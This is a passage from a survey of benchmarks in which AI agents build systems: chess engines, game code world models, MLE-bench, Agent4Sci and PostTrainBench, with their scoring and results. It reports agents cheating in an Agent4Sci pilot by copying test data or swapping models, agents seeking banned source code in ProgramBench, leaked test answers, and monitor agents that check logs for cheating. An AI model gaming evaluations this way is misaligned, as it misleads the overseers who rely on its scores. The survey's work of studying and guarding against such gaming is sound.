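*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the models pick moves themselves. The best agent-built engine is rated 2096. This comparison is not enough to conclude that building an engine adds nothing.

These ratings don't show how much a model gains by writing an engine instead of playing directly. Bhaskar and colleagues compare their estimates with Lichess ratings for blitz (fast chess), whereas the engine ratings come from games against other engines. The models also differ, since the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and on OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4, all older than GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the gain, an evaluator would have the same model play directly and write an engine, then test both against the same opponents.

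The time limit also affects the comparison. Under the engine study's limit, a model that took 30 seconds per move would run out of time on its fifth move. A longer limit would help the model, but it would also let the engine search further. The evaluator has to choose a time per move, apply it to both, and separately count the time and money spent writing the engine, since one engine can play any number of games.

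The evaluator must decide what happens after an illegal move. The player might lose at once, try again, or choose from a list of legal moves. A language model may need another try or the list, though an engine with correct rules never will. Experiments on other games show that this choice can change the result considerably.

### Code world models

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the rules of a game as a Python program. The program, which they call a code world model, lists the legal moves in a position, works out the position after each move and gives the final result. It contains no strategy, and a standard search algorithm uses it to choose moves.

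Gemini wrote a program for each game from a description of the rules and records of five matches. The researchers turned each recorded move into tests, such as whether the program reached the recorded next position. They sent failures back to Gemini until the program passed every test or Gemini reached its call limit. Connect Four took two calls on average, and a new variant of chess took about five.

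The search algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it ran 1,000 simulations from the current position, giving more of them to moves that had done well so far. In most games, it evaluated each new position by playing the game out ten times with random moves.

The researchers tested ten games, four of them invented for the study so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. In five of the ten, both players could see everything. The opponents were a player that moved at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and the same search algorithm using the true rules. The table gives wins per 100 games for the program Gemini wrote, first when it moved first and then when it moved second.

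| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins against the search with true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 8, 7 |
| Connect Four | 100, 100 | 2, 1 | 69, 28 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 89, 93 | 0, 0 | 88, 37 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 100, 100 | 92, 97 | 18, 49 |

All the other games of tic-tac-toe were draws. A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one, and the arena did not show the players which moves were legal. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and nearly every game of generalised chess. The other player's wins in those games are a gain from building, since Gemini had written the code that kept that player's moves legal. But they are weak evidence of better strategy, and a list of legal moves might have removed much of the gap. Connect Four and generalised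 tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play, because almost all of those games ended normally.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a 2026 follow-up, repeated the comparison in Connect Four with code written by a different model. It reports that the code won 29 games and lost one against that same model choosing its own moves. By the formula above, the code leads by about 585 points, though with only 30 games the 95% interval extends roughly 350 points either way. All the model calls for the paper's experiments cost about $2.

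In the five games with hidden information, such as poker, Gemini also wrote code to guess what the player could not see. The program clearly beat Gemini at Bargaining and at Quadranto, a new game, but lost at another new game, Hand of War. For gin rummy, the code never captured the rules properly and predicted only about three quarters of test moves correctly. The program forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against the search with true rules. Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats Gemini in nine of the ten games, including gin rummy, which counts as a win because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games.

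### Credit for the search algorithm

The researchers supplied the search, so only part of the program's strength comes from Gemini. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same division of work, in which the model writes functions for the rules and an existing search algorithm can use them without training.

The player with the true rules shows how well the search plays when the rules are correct. In Connect Four, Gemini's program won 97 of 200 games against it, a nearly even result, because the search was using correct rules that Gemini had written. In backgammon the program won only 15 of 200, even though its code had predicted 99.9% of test moves correctly. This contradicts Lehrach and colleagues' statement that neither player clearly won in any of these games. Since both players used the same search, the likely cause is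 an error in the written rules that the tests rarely reached. Accuracy on individual moves is therefore a poor substitute for results from full games.

Gemini contributed some strategy by writing functions that estimate how good a position is. These functions could replace the random games, but they improved play in only two of the ten games.

Another experiment kept the rules Gemini had written but removed the search. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to play under those rules, over ten million moves. In Connect Four, the network beat Gemini in 92 of 100 games when moving first, but in only 2 when moving second. It lost every game to the version with search. The written rules alone were not enough to produce a strong player. However, the comparison doesn't show how much search contributes, because a better training method might have produced a stronger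 network. This one practised only against random moves, whereas systems such as AlphaZero improve by playing against themselves. The researchers also designed and ran the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could have done that itself.

The chess agents wrote their own search, so their ratings reflect more of their own work. The Codex Rust engine falls in between because it takes its board from a library but has its own search. When the researchers banned the library and started again with Claude Code, the new engine rated 266 points higher but took 55 prompts instead of 3.

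How much existing software an agent should be allowed to use depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A test of what someone could get done with a model should allow public libraries and search algorithms, like the solver in the three-route experiment. But "produce a strong chess player" is then a trivial task, since an agent with internet access could download an engine rated above 3500, far stronger than anything in the study. If the test is about what the model can build, the evaluator has to list the permitted components and enforce the list. Acher and Jézéquel cite ProgramBench, a benchmark that asks agents to rebuild existing software, where models tried to look up the original source in 1–36% of runs despite a ban.

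It also helps to rate the borrowed component alone. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by connecting a small language model to Leela, an existing chess network. Queen reached an estimated rating of 2697, but Leela already plays at a near-superhuman level by itself. Leela is therefore the right comparison for Queen's chess. The language model lets Queen explain its moves but probably adds no playing strength.

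## Predictive models for competitions and scientific problems: MLE-bench and Agent4Sci

An agent can write a chess engine from the rules of the game, without any data, but nobody has written rules for picking out a whale's call in a noisy recording or predicting a taxi fare from the time and place of pick-up. People usually solve these problems by training a model on past examples. A language model can rarely do as well by reading the examples and guessing, so the agent has to prepare the data, choose a type of model, train it and check whether each change helped.

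An error of 0.515 means little by itself, so the evaluator then needs a reference score. MLE-bench compares the agent's score with those of human competitors, and Agent4Sci compares it with that of the best published model.

### Kaggle competitions and human leaderboards

Kaggle runs machine-learning competitions. Teams get a training set with answers and a test set without them, and a leaderboard ranks their predictions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) turns 75 finished Kaggle competitions into an evaluation. The researchers selected them by hand from 586 and sorted them by difficulty. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each of the 22 easiest in under two hours, excluding training time, but would need more than ten hours for each of the 15 hardest.

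Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, MLE-bench makes a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The agent trains on less data than the human teams had and is scored on different test examples. Comparing its score with theirs assumes the old and new test sets are equally hard. As a check, MLE-bench confirmed that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on both.

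MLE-bench awards each submission the medal it would have won on the original leaderboard, and the headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Bronze goes to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in larger ones. Medals are therefore much harder to win in some competitions than in others. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 50 teams for a competition on detecting insults and 3,330 for one on spotting icebergs in radar images. An agent has to finish in the top 40% to win bronze in the insult competition, but in the top 10% in the iceberg competition. Gold requires fifth place in the first (the top 10%) and sixteenth in the second (the top 0.5%).

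### What a file of predictions leaves unchecked

The agent submits only a file of predictions. This lets researchers evaluate any kind of agent, but they have no model to time, retrain or test on new data.

A language model could do some of the competitions directly, for example by reading each comment and judging whether it is insulting. MLE-bench's rules forbid this and require a separate model to make the predictions. To enforce the rules, Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o to search the agents' logs for hand-written answers, calls to outside models and unauthorised files. They also compared the agents' code with the top 50 public solutions to each competition. They found no violations. The rule keeps the benchmark focused on building models, but it also means that MLE-bench has no score for direct answers against which to measure the gain from building a model.

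Some of the test inputs also give away the answers. In one competition, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded. The data include a field for the giver's username, which reveals whether anyone gave. A model that uses this field can score perfectly but would be useless on a new request, which nobody has answered yet. An evaluator who had the model could rerun it without the field, but this is impossible with only a file of predictions. OpenAI's code repository for the benchmark, *mle bench*, lists this leak and three others. OpenAI has not yet fixed them because doing so would invalidate earlier scores.

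### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the first experiments, each agent had 24 hours and one A10, a modest data-centre GPU. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, which sometimes stopped within minutes. Many attempts failed because the agent never submitted a valid file.

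More hardware made little difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU and 10.2% with two, and the researchers found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second one. An agent may therefore use far less hardware than its budget allows.

More attempts helped much more. If an agent wins $c$ medals in $n$ runs of a competition, the estimated chance of at least one medal in $k$ attempts is

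$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that wins a medal in 2 of 16 runs has a 12.5% chance of winning one in a single attempt and a 77% chance of winning at least one in eight. Averaged over all 75 competitions, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

Because the competitions are public, a model may have read winning solutions during training. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They note that this result is not evidence about later models.

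Scores have since risen steeply. These are some of the entries on OpenAI's leaderboard:

| Date | Agent | Language model | Time limit | Attempts with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 hours | 31.6% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Several | 24 hours | 77.8%, with known leakage |

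"Known leakage" means that the developers said their agent used leaked test answers. The four leaks in the repository's list could add at most 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points, so they can't explain all of Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve. But the list may be incomplete, and an agent can benefit from a leak that its developers never notice. Outside the leaderboard, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48.

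It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from better scaffolds. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) point out in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that the published scores nearly always come from different models and hardware, and that the leads are sometimes smaller than the differences between runs of the same agent. They tested four elaborate scaffolds and one plain coding agent on 30 of the competitions, giving each the same models, GPU and 24 hours. The plain agent did at least as well as the elaborate scaffolds with every leading model they tried. An elaborate scaffold scored higher only with a small model, Gemma 4 31B, and the confidence intervals overlapped. In 2024 the choice of scaffold could change GPT-4o's score tenfold, so newer models seem to need much less help from scaffolds.

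Medals are also a noisy measure. *MLE-World* (2026) instead uses the percentage of human entries that a submission beats, because 12 of its 17 competitions never produced a gold and one with a small leaderboard produced more than half of the golds. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. One of its methods had a gold rate 9.8 points higher than another's, but the average percentage of human entries it beat was 4.4 points lower.

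A high medal rate also doesn't mean that agents would do as well in current competitions. *KompeteAI* (2025) found a large gap between its agent's results on MLE-bench and on real Kaggle leaderboards. In *ReX-MLE* (Kenia and colleagues, 2026), most agent submissions on medical-imaging challenges ranked in the bottom percentile of the human experts. Many of those agents used older models, such as GPT-5, so agents with current models may do better. The human competitors also worked under very different time limits (see "Setting time and compute budgets").

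### Agent4Sci: starting from the best published model

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent4Sci, a testbed that uses published models as baselines, since most scientific problems don't have hundreds of teams competing on them. The agent gets a paper, its code and data, and a working copy of the paper's best model, and tries to improve on that model.

The researchers looked for benchmarks with public code and data, a usable test set, room for improvement, and a best model that trains within six hours on one H200 GPU. They left out tasks that involve no training, such as having a language model answer questions. They kept 10 of the 497 papers in the benchmark track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and added 10 benchmarks from other sources. The resulting set has 25 tasks in 11 scientific fields.

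Before testing any agents, Agent4Sci retrained each published model and compared its score with the one in the original paper. Six scores differed by more than chance would explain, because the conditions had changed. CarbonGlobe, which forecasts carbon in forests, had used the test set to choose which version of its model to keep. The retrained model lacked that advantage and had less training data, and its error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. For GTPBD, which maps terraced fields, images from five countries with difficult terrain were unavailable, and the score rose from 57.2 to 69.9.

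Zhong and colleagues measure improvement from these retrained models. If $b$ is the retrained model's score and $s$ is the agent's, the improvement is

$$\Delta\% = \frac{s-b}{|b|} \times 100,$$

with $b - s$ on top when lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced CarbonGlobe's error to 0.515, which is 14.7% better than the retrained model but only 9.8% better than the figure in the paper. Even so, the best agent's score beats the paper's own figure on all 20 benchmarks, although the missing images make that comparison meaningless for GTPBD.

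The formula's result also depends on how a benchmark expresses its scores. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, but the same change reported as a fall in error rate from 10% to 5% counts as 50%. Averages over different benchmarks can therefore be misleading.

Each agent had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours (96 GPU hours) and no human help. It submitted its code and trained model. A second agent then ran the model on test data that the first agent never had access to, and another checked the logs for cheating. The researchers adopted this design after a pilot in which agents cheated on 5 of 12 tasks (see "Copied test data and swapped models"). The checks found no cheating in the main experiment.

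### Results by problem

On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the retrained model. The table gives the average over all 20 benchmarks and the results for a selection of them, including those with the largest and smallest gains.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | 64.4% | 39.0% | 12.8% | 4.6% |
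| Mars-Bench (features on Mars) | 46.4% | 45.2% | 43.9% | 7.6% |
| TreeFinder (dead trees) | 17.8% | 14.3% | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.9% | 8.9% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| MassSpecGym (identifying molecules) | 7.6% | 3.1% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| LITHOS (minerals) | −3.8% | 0.0% | −3.6% | 4.8% |
| ProteinGym (effects of mutations) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Average of all 20 | 10.4% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

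PFDelta and Mars-Bench account for more than half of Opus's average. Without them, Opus averages 5.4% and Sonnet 6.0%, so the order of the top two depends on those two problems. Sonnet was the best agent on nine benchmarks and Opus on six.

A large gain may also mean that the published model was easy to beat. On Mars-Bench, much of Opus's gain came from replacing one standard object detector, RetinaNet, with another, Faster R-CNN, which nearly doubled the score for finding cones on the Martian surface. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and RetinaNet from 2017, so the agent had switched to an older, well-known method that happened to suit the task better. On ProteinGym, which has an established public leaderboard, the agents started from the top-ranked method, and their best gain was 1.1%, the smallest of the 20.

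Researchers have the same problem when they judge each other's work. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) notes that apparent advances often depend on comparisons with weak or poorly tuned baselines, and uses language models to build simple baselines for the models in 36 journal studies. Thirteen of Agent4Sci's 20 benchmarks date from 2025, so other researchers had little time to improve on the original models. Zhong and colleagues also had no human experts attempt the tasks, so nobody knows how much a specialist would have improved the results in the same 12 hours.

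### Separating tuning from other changes

Part of an agent's gain might come from hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) without changing the design. Ordinary software can do this automatically. If tuning explained the whole gain, an evaluator would learn little about whether the agent can find better designs.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 12 hours and eight GPUs but let it tune only the settings already in the published model's configuration. It could use random search or Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick the next settings to try. It could not change the type of model or the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

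| Benchmark | Unrestricted | Tuning only | Had the original authors tuned the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA) | 6.1% | 2.7% | No |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.4% | 3.5% | No |
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.8% | 0.2% | Yes |
| CheMixHub | 11.9% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench | 46.4% | 4.3% | Yes |
| PFDelta | 64.4% | 4.6% | Yes |

Tuning alone produced between 7% and 47% of the unrestricted gain. The share was highest on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the only two of the six benchmarks whose original authors had used fixed settings. The agent gained much less from tuning on the other four, where the original authors had already tuned their models. Six benchmarks are too few to establish this pattern, but it suggests that evaluators should find out how well the original authors tuned a model before crediting an agent for improving it.

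The experiment separates tuning from all other changes, many of which are not new ideas. For example, replacing RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN is not tuning, but it is routine engineering. Zhong and colleagues say that the agents' gains came almost entirely from familiar methods, such as larger models, different pretrained components and better training schedules. To isolate new ideas, an evaluator would need a further test in which the agent could use any standard component but nothing specific to the problem. Even then, someone who knows the field would have to judge what counts as new.

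### PFDelta

PFDelta shows how hard that judgement can be. The task is to work out the voltages throughout an electricity grid from the power that enters and leaves it. At each junction $i$, the power fed in, $S_i$, has to satisfy

$$S_i = V_i \sum_k Y_{ik}^{*} V_k^{*},$$

where $V$ stands for the voltages, $Y$ describes the lines that connect the junctions, and the stars mark complex conjugates. Conventional software solves these equations by repeated approximation, which is slow for large grids. The published model is a neural network that estimates the voltages much faster. Its score, the power-balance loss, measures how far its voltages are from satisfying the equations.

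The original method mainly trained the network to match voltages from known solutions. Opus added a squared form of the power-balance loss to the training objective, so the network also learned to satisfy the power-balance equations. It also raised the weight on matching known solutions from 0.1 to 0.3 and changed how the learning rate falls over time. Together, these changes cut the average loss from 0.39 to 0.14, a 64.4% improvement, compared with 4.6% from tuning alone.

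The added term probably doesn't account for the whole difference. In two repeat runs the agent missed this idea and still gained about 30% (see "How much scores vary from run to run"), so other design changes must have helped too. The general idea also isn't new, since researchers have long trained networks on the equations that their outputs should satisfy. Zhong and colleagues call it an insight into the problem, and the agent did have to notice that it could calculate the score without knowing the correct voltages.

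They then tried to get more such ideas from the agents by giving them "skills", written instructions to review the literature, keep their GPUs busy and ask themselves every hour whether they were only adjusting settings. Opus's average over the 20 benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The researchers wrote the skills after studying failures on these same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. But they show that the agents could do more than their scores under the original instructions suggested.

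With the skills, Opus improved PFDelta by 91.0%. It made the power-balance loss the main target of training, then used the network's answer as a starting point and adjusted the voltages until they nearly satisfied the equations. This is close to what conventional software does. The benchmark is flawed because an agent could get an almost perfect score by skipping the neural network and calling that software. The grids are small enough for the software to solve exactly, and the test doesn't measure how long an answer takes.

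Zhong and colleagues ran a three-day test on a grid with 2,000 junctions and penalised slow answers. Codex with skills combined a neural network with a few steps of the conventional method and cut the loss by 99.5%. Opus with skills used a neural network alone and cut it by 88%. When processing many cases at once, Codex's method took about 54 milliseconds per case and Opus's took 3.3. Which method is better depends on whether the user needs speed or accuracy, but the original score would have measured only accuracy.

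### Best runs and rankings

Zhong and colleagues treat Agent4Sci as a search for discoveries and care most about the best run on each problem. This makes sense for a claim about what is possible. If one run produces a better model of an electricity grid and an independent test confirms it, failures in three other runs don't make the model less useful. The best run also matters most for an inability claim, since an attacker can keep the best of several runs.

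The compute used to reach a best result includes the runs that failed. If a single run has a 10% chance of finding an idea, 20 runs have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. In the main experiment, each agent normally had one run per task, and the best result on a problem is the best of four agents, so it took about 384 GPU hours per task, or 96 per agent. Gemini had more than one try on seven benchmarks because it had failed to save a usable model, and its winning result on TIDMAD came from its fifth run.

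Someone also has to identify the best result, and choosing it by test score favours lucky runs. This matters little for PFDelta's 64.4% but could account for some of ProteinGym's 1.1%. In the experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues, the plain agent won medals in 55.7% of attempts on 14 competitions when it chose which submission to count, and in 60.4% when the evaluators counted the submission with the best hidden test score. In a three-day run on CarbonGlobe, Codex built a combination of models that did 37% better than the published model on its practice data. On the held-out test, its result was 25% worse than the published model's. The test figure seems to be for a single model, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who relied on the practice score would have expected a large improvement.

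Best runs are a poor way to rank agents because they favor inconsistent ones. Suppose one agent improves a model by 10% every time, and another improves it by 30% in a quarter of its runs and not at all in the rest. The steady agent has the higher average, 10% against 7.5%. But if each gets four runs, the erratic agent's best result beats the steady agent's 68% of the time. A fair ranking would need several runs of each agent on every problem, with the same number for every agent. Zhong and colleagues did not do this, and they say their averages should not be used as a leaderboard.

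## Language models post-trained by agents: PostTrainBench

For Kaggle competitions and Agent4Sci, agents trained models that each do one narrow job, such as finding dead trees. In *PostTrainBench*, the agent post-trains a small base language model, producing the same kind of system that it runs on.

### The task

Each task pairs a base model with a target benchmark. The base models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, medical advice and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. A full evaluation covers all 28 pairs and takes up to 280 GPU hours, or about $840 at the rental prices the researchers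 assumed.

The agent gets ten hours on one H100 and internet access, but no training data, starter code or suggested method. It can run a script to score any version of its model on the target benchmark, and it has to leave its best version in a named folder for the evaluators to score. Another agent reads the code for signs of cheating, and a run that broke the rules gets the base model's score (see "Copied test data and swapped models").

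In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The base model solved none of the 20 problems Opus tried it on. Opus found a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval. It began training on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time training finished. The scoring script then crashed because a configuration file was missing. Opus downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7%. In the last hour, Opus trained the model again on 30,000 examples, and it reached 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in fees for using Opus.

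The final test is not fully held out. The rules forbid training on the test questions, but they let the agent read them and score its model on them as often as time allows, which can inflate the final score.

### How the score combines seven benchmarks

For each benchmark, the evaluators average the agent's scores over the four base models. They then take a weighted average over the seven benchmarks. If $b_i$ is the base models' average on benchmark $i$ and $o_i$ is the average for the official instruction-tuned versions, the weight is

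$$w_i = \frac{1/(o_i - b_i)}{\sum_j 1/(o_j - b_j)}.$$

A benchmark therefore gets more weight if official post-training raised its score by less. On AIME 2025, the mathematics competition, the official models scored 29.2% and the base models 1.7%. The gap is 27.5 points, and its inverse is 0.0364. Dividing that by 0.1606, the sum of all seven inverses, gives AIME a weight of about 0.23. The table shows the same calculation for every benchmark, along with the published weights applied to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026.

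| Benchmark | Base models | Official models | Weight | Opus 4.6 | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 29.2% | 0.2265 | 5.0% | 1.13 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 36.2% | 0.2246 | 25.5% | 5.73 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical conversations) | 9.5% | 43.3% | 0.1841 | 18.8% | 3.46 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8% | 71.5% | 0.1061 | 24.7% | 2.62 |
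| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 87.0% | 0.0936 | 41.0% | 3.84 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3% | 70.2% | 0.0904 | 7.8% | 0.71 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 85.0% | 0.0746 | 75.9% | 5.66 |
| Total | | | 1 | | 23.15 |

The total matches the published 23.2% apart from rounding. One percentage point on AIME adds three times as much to the total as one on BFCL, and AIME, GPQA and HealthBench account for almost two thirds of the weight.

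But agents can gain far more points on BFCL, and the formula exactly offsets this. Multiplying a benchmark's weight by its own gap always gives 1/0.1606, or about 6.2. Closing the whole gap therefore adds 6.2 points to the overall score, whichever benchmark it is. If $\bar f$ is the share of the gap that an agent closes, averaged over the seven benchmarks, then

$$\text{score} \approx 7.5 + 43.6\,\bar f,$$

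where 7.5 is the base models' score and 43.6 is the distance from there to the official models' 51.1. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap on average. It closed 89% on BFCL, 61% on GPQA and only 12% on AIME. BFCL has the smallest weight but supplied more than a third of the overall gain.

A benchmark with a small gap can still be easy to improve on. GPQA is multiple choice, so guessing would score 25%, but the base models score 8.5% because they often fail to answer in the required format. An agent that taught them to name one option at random would add 16.5 × 0.2246 = 3.7 points to its overall score. Opus 4.6's models averaged 25.5%, about the same as guessing, so nearly a quarter of its overall gain may reflect no knowledge of science. The researchers expected this kind of formatting work to make scores up to about 30% relatively easy to reach, but thought that approaching the official models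 would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers.

### Results in March 2026

Three other agents came close to Opus 4.6's 23.2%: Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6%, GPT-5.2 with 21.4% and GPT-5.4 with 20.2%. Scores had risen quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later. A few agents did no better than the untrained base models. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without producing valid weights.

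The agents look better against the 7.5% baseline than against the 18.1% that the same base models reached with no training when the prompt included worked examples. This comparison is discussed in "Estimating how much the build route adds".

In three cases, an agent-trained model outscored the official version of the same model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's version scores 67%. An agent-trained SmolLM3 reached 91% on the same benchmark, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. On GPQA, an agent-trained Gemma scored 33% and the official one 31%. GPQA has 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

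The function-calling results are too large to dismiss that way, and the agents had ten GPU hours, while official post-training takes thousands. But Google was training Gemma to chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent had to improve one score, which it could check as it worked. The part of BFCL used here also tests a narrow skill, producing a single command with exactly the right arguments. Since the evaluators test each model only on its target benchmark, the results don't show what Gemma lost elsewhere. These results are also selected, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on BFCL over the four base models.

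The wins are therefore weak evidence that agents could replace a company's post-training team. They matter more for an inability claim, because someone who wants a model for one dangerous task may not care whether it gets worse at other tasks. But that person would need suitable training data and a reliable way to score the model. Both are available for function calling, since BFCL can be used for scoring and there are plenty of examples on the internet.

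### What the agents did

The agents could choose any training method, but they all mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Most of the data came from public collections. Sometimes an agent wrote its own examples. For instance, Opus 4.5 wrote questions about headaches, with suitable answers, to train Gemma for HealthBench.

Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always after supervised fine-tuning. Their method, GRPO, has the model being trained answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score better than the others. The agents rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

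Agents also differed in how many weights they trained. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes much less memory. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in almost every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used full fine-tuning in about two thirds of tasks.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see how often agents changed strategy. It counted a switch to a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, but not a learning rate adjustment or a bug fix. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training jobs (2.1%) involved a change of strategy.

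The first choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code began with full fine-tuning in 71.9% of cases, and Codex began with LoRA or a similar method in 89.5%. Even on AIME, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of the pairs. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at carrying out a chosen strategy. That description fits the 900 runs that reached training better than the whole set, because the other 438 never started a training job.

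Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what would make an agent change its strategy. They gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed each version of the model. The tests used Qwen3-1.7B on three benchmarks, with four A800 GPUs instead of one H100. This help raised the share of the gap closed from 48.6% to 75.1% and the average HumanEval score from 32.0% to 62.8%, but the agent kept to its first strategy. It adopted all 22 of its adviser's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, it wrote a reinforcement-learning script but never ran it.

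In another experiment, a person told the agent once, partway through a run, to switch strategies. The researchers compared these runs with ones where the agent continued by itself from the same saved model with the same time left. The redirected runs scored higher on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agents can carry out other strategies but don't decide to try them. The experiment can't separate the effect of switching from the effect of the person's choice of strategy, so some of the gain may come from human expertise.

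### How much the scaffold changes the score

In the March results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many companies' models. An evaluator who had used only OpenCode would have concluded that the model could barely improve on the base models' 7.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less, from 18.1% with Google's scaffold to 14.9% with OpenCode, and Opus 4.5 scored about 17% with either Claude Code or OpenCode. Each OpenCode score comes from a single run per task.

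Researchers have since built scaffolds specifically for post-training. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent separate tools and rules for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. With GPT-5.4 it scored 26.9%, compared with 19.0% for the same model in Codex. Higher scores on BFCL account for 5.5 points of the 7.9-point difference.

The advantage may not carry over to other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* reports tests with the AutoTrainess tools on a weaker GPU. GPT-5.4 scored 26.2%, close to the earlier result. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%, barely above its 27.2% with plain Codex on the official leaderboard. The comparison is rough because the hardware and some settings differed, but it fits the finding by Brilliantov and colleagues that stronger models need less help from elaborate scaffolds.

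*TrainExplorer* attempts to fix the problem Lim and colleagues identified. A planning agent first searches a library of more than 300 papers and lists training methods and data sources that might suit the task. A second agent picks an earlier attempt and proposes just one change to it, which makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. A third writes the code and trains the model, and a fourth compares the result with the earlier attempt.

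Using the language model GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code scored 31.7%. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one training job to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, TrainExplorer's score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage, and to 34.2% when its agents could change several parts at once. Without planning, it scored slightly below Claude Code's 33.0% on the same base model, so the extra agents were of little use without a list of alternatives to try.

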